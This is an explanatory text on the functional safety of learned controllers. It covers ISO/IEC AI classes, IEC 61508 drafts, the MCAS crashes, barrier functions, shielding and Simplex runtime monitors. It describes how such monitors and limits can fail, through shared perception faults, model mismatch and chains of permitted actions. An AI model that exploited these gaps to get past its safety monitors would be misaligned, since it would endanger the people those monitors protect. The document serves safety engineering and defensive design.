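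TR 5469 was the first attempt by the ISO and IEC to define more precisely which uses of AI are a problem. It is a technical report, which means, as Becker and colleagues explain, that it gives information and is not binding. It sorts AI by how well engineers can assure the technology and by what it does in the plant.

There are three technology classes:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under the existing functional safety standards.
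- Class II is AI for which those standards are not enough, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that would give it the properties it needs.
- Class III is AI for which nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

These classes depend on the available evidence, so a technique can move from one to another as methods improve. According to ISO/IEC, a model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets the safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects its inputs to its outputs. This is much harder where the physics is too complex or too small in scale for anyone to have such a model. A small network that estimates the vessel's temperature from two readings might be class I or II. A large language model deciding when to vent the vessel would very probably be class III.

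The usage levels run from A to D, and A and B have two versions each. The last column gives examples for the pressure vessel.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make the safety function's decisions automatically | A network decides when to trip the vessel |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make those decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the trip's own sensor |
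| B1 | A development tool that can make decisions automatically about the function under development | A program generates the trip's logic |
| B2 | A development tool that cannot make such decisions | A program suggests extra tests for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller raises the number of demands on the trip |
| D | Outside the safety function and, because of separation and control of its behaviour, unable to affect it | A program on the office network forecasts sales |

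Under this scheme, engineers have no accepted way to use class III technology at level A1. At level D, the AI has no special requirements to meet, but engineers must show that the separation works. The allocation procedure aims to keep learned components out of levels A and B. It usually cannot place a process controller at level D, because a controller that moves the feed valve affects how often the pressure rises. The vessel's controller belongs at level C, and its effect on the trip is the figure D in the worked example.

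Level B deserves more attention than it usually gets. A plant that excludes every learned component from its control room still depends on one if a language model wrote the trip's code, though engineers can at least read that code and check it against the specification.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The committee responsible for IEC 61508 has used these classes in the standard's third edition. In the draft that IEC circulated for a vote from February to May 2025, the scope of part 1 covers class I software, and it covers class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software. If the final text keeps this wording, engineers will have to argue about which class a component belongs to instead of about row 5 of a table.

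A note in the draft could mislead buyers because it allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A manufacturer could therefore sell a processor certified to SIL 3 for running neural networks. The certificate would cover faults in the chip, but not whether the network running on it recognises a hand.

The draft of part 3, on software, is less clear. In the version that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment, the scope section applies the standard to class I and then names classes II and III after a semicolon, without conditions. This looks like an editing error, since part 1 is explicit about class II, but someone who read only part 3 could conclude that the standard covers all three classes.

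Neither document was finished by the autumn of 2026. According to its status page, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the final draft of part 1, is still in development, and voting closes on 13 November 2026. Its summary of changes confirms that the scope now includes a clarification on AI, but does not repeat the wording about classes. The summary for part 3, which has the same closing date, mentions a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives an expected publication date of early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition and its row 5 remain in force. Sovrano and Masetti had expected that by 2024 the standard would adapt or be replaced.

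Unlike TR 5469, which has the same title, TS 22440 is a technical specification and can therefore contain requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* became a three-part project in May 2024, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to design safety functions, according to the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC records that comments on the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, when it was still a committee draft, an early stage with more votes to follow. The route for class II therefore depends on a second document whose parts may not all be ready when the third edition appears.

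### Advice to operators of critical infrastructure

Operators of power grids, waterworks and refineries have more immediate guidance from cybersecurity agencies. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA wrote the document with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

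The nine agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently, and that a language model can mislead an operator by inventing a plausible but false answer. They expect language models to work mainly on business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant.

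The agencies are less strict about smaller learned components. They note that some modern controllers already run lightweight, pre-trained models close to the machinery, for tasks that include detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. Maintaining a safe state is very like a safety function, but the agencies do not say what evidence a model would need before doing it. They do warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards such plants require. Their guidance contains no safety integrity levels or failure probabilities, so an engineer still needs IEC 61508 to decide whether a given use is acceptable.

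CISA and its partners advise operators to limit how much AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. These measures support the separation that allocation depends on.

One of their warnings is that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skill of running the plant by hand. This matters because engineers often count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. If the operator looks mainly at a display that the learned controller produces, a single error in the controller can both cause the dangerous rise and hide it from the operator. An engineer who counts the operator's response as a layer should therefore provide an alarm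 that comes straight from an independent sensor.

### Nuclear reactors and Sizewell B

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem decades ago, when reactor designers began to replace hardwired protection circuits with computers. In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that applicants must consider a software fault that disables every copy of a digital protection system at once. If such a fault could defeat a safety function, the applicant had to provide a different means of protection that the same fault was unlikely to affect. This could perform the same function or another that would protect the plant. In 2023, the NRC allowed applicants to use risk calculations to justify other solutions, but they must still address such faults.

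These rules do not mention neural networks, but they clearly apply to a network copied into four protection channels, because every copy has the same faults. Sovrano and Masetti go further and list IEC 60880, a standard for the most important software in nuclear plants, among those that ban AI. Their reading of IEC 61508 is a reason to treat that claim with some caution. In 2024, the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications. Under these, a system needs more care if its failure would have worse consequences or if it can do more without people. The considerations do not prohibit AI outright, but a network with sole control of a reactor trip would rank high on both measures.

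The British precedent is Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast that started up in 1995. Its primary protection system is a set of computers running roughly 100,000 lines of code. They monitor the reactor, shut it down and start the emergency cooling. The British cap of 10⁻⁴ on claims for software left this primary system a factor of 1,000 short of the target of 10⁻⁷, so the designers added a secondary protection system, built from hardwired magnetic logic without any software. If the secondary system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and the two fail independently, then

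10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The secondary system protects only against the more frequent faults, those expected more often than about once in 1,000 years. For rarer faults, the primary system's 10⁻⁴ probability of failure is low enough to keep the frequency of an unprotected accident below 10⁻⁷ a year. This limited scope kept the secondary system simple, which is much of its value.

Although there was a back-up, the regulator still wanted evidence that the software had been produced by excellent methods and, separately, that it had been independently checked. Specialists from outside the supplier analysed the code mathematically, and the plant's owner ran a large programme of automated tests. Even after all this work, no one could claim a figure better than the cap of 10⁻⁴.

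The multiplication also assumes that the two systems fail independently, which nobody can fully prove. Both depend on the same safety analysis, which determined what they should measure and at what values they should act. If an error in that analysis made both fail once in a million demands, the combined PFD would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or 11 times the target. In the draft third edition, IEC similarly bars engineers from setting a target below 10⁻⁵ per demand for a single electronic safety-related system, which the committee considers the best achievable for relatively complex systems at present.

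Suppose a designer proposed to replace Sizewell B's primary computers with a neural network. The network could not be credited with the PFD of 10⁻⁴ allowed for the existing software, because there is no specification to analyse its code against. That would leave only the hardwired system, whose PFD of 10⁻³ is 10,000 times the required 10⁻⁷. Since no single electronic system can be credited with a PFD better than 10⁻⁵, the designer would need at least two independent conventional systems to meet the requirement. With those in place, the network would add nothing to the safety case and would be more useful in another role, such as warning of worn pumps.

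The hardwired back-up works because a few measurements, such as neutron flux and coolant pressure, show when a reactor is in trouble, and because the control rods fall into the core when their power is cut. The pressure vessel has the same advantages, but a car that must brake for a pedestrian lacks them, because no simple circuit can tell a pedestrian from a shadow. Designers without a simple measurement to rely on have the best reason to put a learned component inside the safety function, and standards written for them have started to set out the evidence they would need.

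## Limiting the commands a learned component can give

Engineers can reduce the demands on the safety function by restricting the commands that the learned controller can give. With the worst command, the pressure vessel's trip valve opened 0.2 bar below the rupture pressure. Engineers can calculate, without understanding the controller, that if it could raise the pressure only half as fast, the same valve would open at 2.8 bar, doubling the margin to 0.4 bar.

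### Fixed limits

The simplest limits are fixed numbers. They can restrict how large a command is, how fast it takes effect, how long it lasts, or the total of all commands.

| Limit on | Example on the pressure vessel | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | The feed valve opens no more than halfway | A metal stop on the valve stem |
| Rate | The valve takes at least 30 seconds to open | The gearing of the motor that turns it |
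| Duration | The heater runs at full power for at most five minutes at a time | A separate timer that cuts the power |
| Total effect | No more than 2 m³ of feed enters in one batch | A measuring tank that holds only 2 m³, or separate software that adds up the flow |

A metal stop limits how far a valve can open, whatever the controller commands, and nobody can move it over the plant network. Because the stop is fixed, engineers have to set it for the worst conditions. Separate software can adjust the limit to the circumstances, but it may contain errors, and someone can change its settings. Penalizing the controller during training for opening the valve too far doesn't limit its authority, because the penalty works only if the controller turns out as its designers hoped.

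A limit on each command does not limit the combined effect of repeated commands. A controller that may run the heater for up to five minutes at a time can switch it off for a second and start again. A limit on total running time prevents this, but something has to track the total, and an engineer has to decide what resets it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing got that last decision wrong in the conventional software of the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS made the column feel heavier by tilting the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and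 the oncoming air) was too high.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the original MCAS design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect when the aircraft flies slowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) gives the rate of movement as 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation lasted about nine seconds.

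MCAS therefore had limits on the size, rate and duration of each command, but not on the total movement. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. If the pilots used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset when they released the switches. Five seconds later, if the angle of attack still appeared too high, it could command another full movement. The FAA found that after several of these movements, pilots could not counter the stabiliser with the elevator, the surface they move with the control column.

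MCAS's trigger was also weak because it relied on only one of each aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors during any flight. Indonesia's final report on the first crash lists this reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

The NTSB, America's accident investigator, reports flight-recorder data from both crashes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor indicated an angle about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered each movement with the trim switches, but did not fully offset the last few. All 189 people on board died.

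On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the sensor readings differed by 59 degrees. After MCAS had activated twice, the crew appear to have used the cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two brief trim inputs by the pilots about half a minute before impact, so the motor must have been connected again. Five seconds after these inputs, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

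Pilots could stop MCAS, and a different crew had done so on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. The FAA took that flight as evidence that an average crew could handle the fault, and it first required pilots to follow a revised procedure. After the second crash, it required a design in which safe flight would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out such a procedure.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault behind it. In the real flights, that fault also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing repeated the assessment after the change of March 2016 and kept the rating. That June, a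 Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety issue.

The FAA was poorly placed to catch the error. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports an inspector general's finding that Boeing submitted no documents detailing the increase in power. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions, identifies a more general weakness in how modified aircraft are certified. The process covers only what has changed and whatever the changes affect. The sensors had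 not changed and MCAS did not affect them, so the process could miss the danger they posed to MCAS.

Boeing already had a safer design in the earlier MCAS on the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. According to the House Transportation Committee, that version moved the stabiliser only once per activation, had less power, and used at least two sensors. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

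The 737 MAX returned to service with similar restrictions. According to the FAA, MCAS no longer acts if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, which would have blocked it on both fatal flights. It activates once for each period of high angle of attack, and its nose-down commands during that period cannot add up to more than one full activation. It also stops if the stabiliser passes a position beyond which the pilots would not have enough elevator left to control the aircraft.

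### Limits that depend on the state

The last of those restrictions depends on the stabiliser's current position. Control engineers have a general method for writing such limits, called the control barrier function. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed its modern form and applied it to cruise control and lane keeping in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2017).

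The engineer first chooses a function h of the system's state x, such that h(x) ≥ 0 means the state is safe. The states that satisfy this make up the safety envelope, and h works as a measure of the remaining margin. Every command must then keep

dh/dt ≥ −γh(x)

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. When h reaches zero, the right-hand side is zero too, so the margin can't shrink any further. If h starts at h₀, it can never fall below h₀e^(−γt), and the system stays inside the envelope.

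A filter between the learned controller and the plant applies this condition. If the controller requests a command u_req, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − u_req)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh(x)

This gives the permitted command closest to the requested one. When the request already satisfies the condition, it goes through unchanged.

Take a tank with a floor area of 2 m² that must not fill above 5 m. The level x is 4.5 m, liquid flows out at 0.3 m³ a minute, and a learned controller sets the inflow u. The margin is h = 5 − x, or 0.5 m. The level rises at (u − 0.3)/2 metres a minute, and the margin shrinks at the same rate. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the condition is

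−(u − 0.3)/2 ≥ −0.1 × 0.5

which simplifies to u ≤ 0.4. If the controller requests 0.8 m³ a minute, the filter cuts it to 0.4. Without the filter, the tank would reach its limit in two minutes. With it, the level rises at 0.05 m a minute at first and then more and more slowly. After 23 minutes, it is at 4.95 m and the permitted inflow is down to 0.31.

γ determines how early the filter acts. At 0.1 per minute, the filter starts to trim a request for 0.8 m³ a minute when the tank is half full. At 1 per minute, it does not trim the same request until the level reaches 4.75 m, which allows more production but requires better measurements.

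Choosing h takes more care when a command acts slowly. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the distance to the obstacle is a poor choice, because a car one metre away at high speed still has a positive margin and no way to stop. The engineer has to subtract the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance, v the speed and a the deceleration the brakes can deliver. At 20 metres a second, with brakes that manage 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 m to stop. If the obstacle is 50 m away, its real margin is 10 m.

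The filter needs a model of the tank or car but no information about the network that produced the request. For the tank, the optimisation reduces to one line of arithmetic, which an engineer can check by conventional methods. Systems with many constraints need a numerical solver, which is harder to verify. Some researchers train a neural network to represent h. Safety then depends on a learned component again, unless someone can prove that the condition holds for that network.

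### Shielding

Barrier functions suit quantities that change smoothly, but many rules concern discrete steps, such as "once the pump starts, it must run for at least three minutes". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced a method for enforcing such rules. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield blocks any action that would break a logical rule, either by offering the program only safe actions or by replacing an unsafe choice.

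Engineers build the shield in advance from a simplified model of the plant and a rule in formal logic. They calculate every state from which the plant can obey the rule indefinitely, whatever its surroundings do. During operation, the shield permits only actions that keep the plant in those states.

Suppose the tank's pump delivers 0.8 m³ a minute and has to run for three minutes once it starts. The level would rise by 0.75 m, so the shield blocks any start above 4.25 m. A check covering only the next minute would allow a start at 4.5 m, and the pump would then either overflow the tank or have to stop before the three minutes were up. If the outflow might stop at any moment, the level could rise by 1.2 m, so the shield would block any start above 3.8 m.

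A shield can work during training as well as afterwards, so the program can experiment without causing accidents. But a program trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so removing the shield later can be more dangerous than never having used one.

The advance calculation also grows quickly with the number of quantities it covers. If engineers divide each quantity into 100 steps, three quantities give a million states and six give a trillion. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Asger Horn Brorholt and colleagues gave each of several learning agents its own smaller shield and proved that the shields together enforced the overall rule. In two case studies, this cut the computing time from hours to seconds.

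In 2025, Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun tested how much the quality of the rules matters. Their system, AgentSpec, checks each action of an agent based on a language model against written rules as it comes up, and stops the action if it breaks one. It does not need a full shield's advance calculation. With hand-written rules, it prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents controlling robots, with delays measured in milliseconds. When a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the rules, they caught only 71 per cent of the hazards in the robot tasks and kept autonomous vehicles from breaking traffic laws in five of eight scenarios. The enforcement mechanism was the same in both cases, so the hazards that got through were ones the generated rules did not cover.

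### Where limits fail

A barrier function's guarantee applies only to the plant described in its model. Suppose the tank's drain becomes partly blocked and the outflow falls from 0.3 to 0.1 m³ a minute, but the filter's model still assumes 0.3. When the level is 4.5 m, the filter still permits an inflow of 0.4 m³ a minute, and the level rises three times as fast as the model predicts. If the controller keeps requesting the maximum permitted inflow, the tank overflows in about four minutes, even though every command satisfies the barrier condition as the filter calculates it.

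The engineer could assume the drain is fully blocked and set the outflow in the model to zero. The tank would then be safe with any degree of blockage. But with the drain working normally, the filter would keep the level from settling above 3.5 m, and the owner would lose 30 per cent of the tank's capacity.

Delayed measurements cause a similar error. If the level reading is two minutes old and the tank is filling at 0.25 m a minute, the true level is 0.5 m above the reading. With γ at 1 per minute, the filter would start to act at a reading of 4.75 m, when the true level was already 0.25 m over the limit. With γ at 0.1, it would start to act at a reading of 2.5 m, and the same delay would do no harm.

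Sequences of permitted actions are harder to guard against. Suppose a reactor has two sensible interlocks. The controller may add feed only while the vessel is cool, and may heat the vessel only while the feed valve is shut. A controller that obeys both can fill the cool vessel with unreacted feed, shut the valve and turn on the heat. All the feed then reacts at once, possibly releasing heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. MCAS failed in a similar way, since every movement of the stabiliser was within its limit.

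Checking the sequences one by one is impractical, because even ten permitted actions can form a million sequences of six. It is usually better to limit the quantity that builds up, such as the amount of unreacted feed in the vessel or the position of the stabiliser. This works only for hazards someone has thought of. An experienced operator might never fill a cold reactor, but training favours any sequence that earns more reward, including ones no person would try. The permissions of AI agents in software have the same weakness.

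Two limits can also conflict. Suppose the liquid entering the tank first cools a machine, which needs a flow of at least 0.5 m³ a minute. When the level is above 4 m, the barrier function permits less than that, so no command satisfies both limits and the optimisation has no solution. A carelessly written filter might then repeat its last command or pass the controller's request through unchanged. Engineers have to decide beforehand which limit to relax, or have the system switch to another controller before the limits conflict.

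Finally, people remove limits that get in their way. Germany's association of accident insurers, the HVBG, estimated in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006) that workers had bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. These were mostly guards and interlocks on conventional machines, but an operator whose tank never fills above 3.5 m has the same motive. Relaxing a limit can be the right decision, and the original 0.6 degrees was too little for MCAS to work at low speed. But whoever relaxes a limit has to repeat the hazard analysis with the new figure, including the faults that could trigger the larger command. Recording each time the limiter intervenes, and how much it changes the command, helps engineers find an overly tight limit before someone disconnects the limiter.

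## Monitoring a learned controller and switching to a verified one

A command filter limits the learned controller's commands but leaves it in control. Engineers can instead design the system to switch to a simpler, verified controller when it approaches an unsafe state. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor corrects or replaces an unverified component's outputs before they cause harm. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001).

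### The parts of the Simplex architecture

Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software online, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A new controller might perform better than the old one, but nobody had yet shown that it was safe, so engineers kept a simpler one ready to take over. A learned controller might also perform better without having been shown to be safe, and in its case the problem is permanent.

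On the pressure vessel, the design would have four parts:

- The learned controller runs the vessel most of the time and aims for high output.
- The verified controller is simple enough to analyse. It might hold the feed at a low rate and keep the cooling on.
- The monitor reads the temperature and pressure and works out whether the verified controller could still bring the vessel back to safe conditions.
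- The switching rule determines when the verified controller takes over and when the learned controller gets control back.

The trip valve in the earlier calculations shuts the plant down, whereas a verified controller can keep it running at lower output. The safety case depends on the verified controller, the monitor, the switch, and the sensors and valves they use, so the learned controller can be as complicated as its designers like.

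ASTM International published an aviation standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The design it describes surrounds an unverified "complex function" with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, all of which engineers verify by conventional methods. They still have to work out when the monitor should switch to a recovery function, which depends on the aircraft.

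### The recoverable set

Like the barrier function for braking, the monitor has to account for the case where the car has not yet hit an obstacle but no longer has room to stop. It therefore has to keep the car inside the recoverable set, the states from which the verified controller can still keep the car safe.

The switch also has to come before the edge of the recoverable set. The monitor needs time to detect the problem and the brakes need time to respond, and the learned controller's last commands remain in effect meanwhile. If the car is travelling at speed v, the delay is τ, the learned controller may accelerate at a during the delay, and the brakes then slow the car at b, the distance needed is

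d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. The table gives the result for a car travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle.

| Delay | During the delay | Braking | Distance at which to switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m |
| 0.3 s | The car coasts | 6 m/s² | 39.3 m |
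| 0.3 s | The car accelerates at 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 42.5 m |
| 0.4 s | The car accelerates at 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 45.7 m |
| 0.3 s | The car accelerates at 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 60.7 m |

An engineer who assumed the car would coast would set the monitor to switch at 39.3 m. If the learned controller accelerated instead, the car would hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s (22 km/h). As in the hazard analysis, it is prudent to assume that the learned controller will give the worst command it can. Limiting the acceleration it can command therefore lets the monitor switch later. A wet road affects the switching distance far more than the delay or the acceleration does.

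For most systems, engineers cannot write the recoverable set as a single formula, so they calculate a region that they know lies inside it. Making this region too large is dangerous, while making it too small causes the monitor to take over unnecessarily. Nesti and colleagues add that one bad command can move a fast system from a state inside the region to an unrecoverable one in a single step. The monitor should therefore check the state it predicts for the next step rather than the current state.

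How far ahead the monitor should predict depends on how accurate its model is. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) tested this on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The monitor made a decision every 50 milliseconds, and the main controller's commands were deliberately corrupted. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the monitor, predicting one step ahead always kept the robot within the limit. The same setting let the real robot stray by up to 11.4 m.

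In a more realistic simulator, which included wheel slip and sensor noise, predicting ten steps ahead appeared to be enough. On the real robot, it still failed in three of 43 interventions when the monitor could choose between two verified controllers. Only predicting 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead worked in every set-up, with a largest deviation of 0.68 m.

That setting produced 70 interventions without a failure. By the test-time formula, this supports a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 1 in 23, and only for demands like those in the experiment. Evidence for a lower PFD would have to come from the mathematical analysis, which had not included the wheel slip that caused trouble on the real robot. Jäger and colleagues propose adding such effects to the analysis so that engineers no longer have to find the prediction time by trial.

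### Laboratory tests with neural networks

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems around small neural networks. In each, the network and the verified controller shared one chip, and a program called a hypervisor divided the chip's processors and memory between them. They intended this separation to keep a software crash or cyberattack on the network's side from reaching the monitor.

The first system balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an index from the angles and speeds of the arm and the pendulum. The index was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The verified controller took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back when it fell to 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum and the network began to lose control of it, the verified controller took over and the pendulum recovered.

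The monitor also switched if the network's output did not arrive in time, which is useful because neural networks often run on software with unpredictable delays. The controller had to complete each cycle within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, so a slightly larger network could have missed the deadline. Nesti and colleagues left out predicting the next state because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. They report that this caused no problems in their experiments.

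The second system was a small rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor using a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the monitor limited its speed first to 1.5 metres a second and then to 1, and finally stopped it. The rover stopped in time when the researchers drove it at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres a second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover several times, but the rover still completed the course.

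These experiments show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they give almost no evidence of how often it would fail. In ordinary runs, the network never output a speed above 1 metre a second, so the speed limits never took effect.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The most convincing service record belongs to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a monitor that takes over from human pilots and entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot rolled the wings level and pulled up. Checking that path against the terrain directly tests whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable set. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system takes control and performs the maneuver.

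The system waits until almost the last moment to intervene, because F-16 pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate frequent interruptions. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns.

This is good evidence that a simple monitor can safely take control of a fast aircraft from a controller nobody can verify. But a count of rescues does not give a failure rate, because it leaves out the dives the system failed to stop and the times it pulled up unnecessarily. The task also suits a monitor unusually well, because the terrain is fixed and mapped and the recovery manoeuvre is nearly always the same. Monitoring a car is harder because the monitor has to detect pedestrians, who are not on any map.

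The F-16's system also protects against only one hazard. A monitor detects only the problems it was designed to check for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) shows this in simulations of a car whose planner sometimes skipped checkpoints, entered forbidden areas or left too little fuel to finish. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the completion rate to 73 per cent. It still let the car enter forbidden areas in 15 per cent of runs, down from 31 per cent.

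### Protections that fail together

Suppose a learned controller gives an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, and the protection, meaning the monitor, switch and verified controller together, fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two fail independently, the accident rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ an hour

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the unsafe commands share a cause with a failure of the protection, such as fog that hides an obstacle from both. Those cases alone contribute

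10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ an hour

The accident rate is then about 100 times higher than in the first calculation. Making the protection ten times as reliable in all other cases would barely change that rate. To reduce the contribution from shared causes to 10⁻⁷ an hour, engineers would have to ensure that no more than one unsafe command in 10,000 had such a cause.

Developers could not show by testing alone that the controller and its monitor rarely fail together. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, they would need to observe about 30,000 unsafe commands without a shared failure, which would take 30 million hours at one unsafe command per 1,000 hours. The argument for independence therefore has to rest mainly on the design, such as the use of sensors that work on different physical principles.

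In a vehicle, perception is the most likely shared cause of failure. If a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian and the monitor relies on the same network, the pedestrian is missing from both the controller's and the monitor's data. The braking formula is still correct, but the distance it uses is wrong.

Nesti and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping camera images out of the rover's monitor, since lighting and perspective make distances estimated from images less reliable. But the learned controller steered by the same LiDAR distances that the monitor used, so both could have missed a glass door that the laser passed through.

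Larger models make separation harder. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex for systems that contain large language or vision models. They would convert the models' outputs into an explicit description of objects and their positions, which monitors and verification tools could then check. They acknowledge that perception errors carry over into this description, so they propose that the perception component report "unknown" when its inputs are outside the conditions it was designed for. The rest of the system could then respond cautiously.

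That remedy works only if the component can recognise unfamiliar inputs. A network's own uncertainty estimates are a weak basis for this. *GURU* (2026), which proposes monitors for groups of AI agents in engineering work, cites evidence that such estimates get worse on data that differ from the training data, where an independent check is most needed.

### Letting a monitor use some learned perception

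Strict separation also has a drawback, because a monitor without learned perception has very little information about its surroundings. Sha and several colleagues had earlier developed Perception Simplex, a version of Simplex that uses a conventional algorithm to detect obstacles in LiDAR data. The algorithm has been proven to detect any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. This guarantee limits how fast the car can safely drive. If the algorithm were guaranteed to detect an important obstacle only within 30 metres, the car in the braking example would have to stay below about 16 metres per second.

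The algorithm cannot tell whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane, so the car stops for obstacles it could safely pass. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Synergistic Simplex* by letting the monitor use lane markings detected by a neural network. The monitor still brakes fully for obstacles in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane.

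The paper derives a rule for which learned outputs the monitor may use. For example, a monitor that protects against errors in the learned obstacle detector may use the output of a lane detector that neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. The monitor may not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single error there could corrupt both the detector and its check. The paper leaves outputs that depend on the obstacle detector for later work, since using them would create a loop.

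In simulation, the researchers made the learned system fail to detect a parked obstacle and ran each set-up ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in every run without a monitor and in none with either version of the monitor. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car completed only one of ten runs with the older monitor, but seven of ten with the version that used lane information.

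Bansal and colleagues also tested the reverse link, in which the monitor gives the obstacle's position to the planner and lets it propose another route before braking. In a different simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. They did not test both links together in one vehicle.

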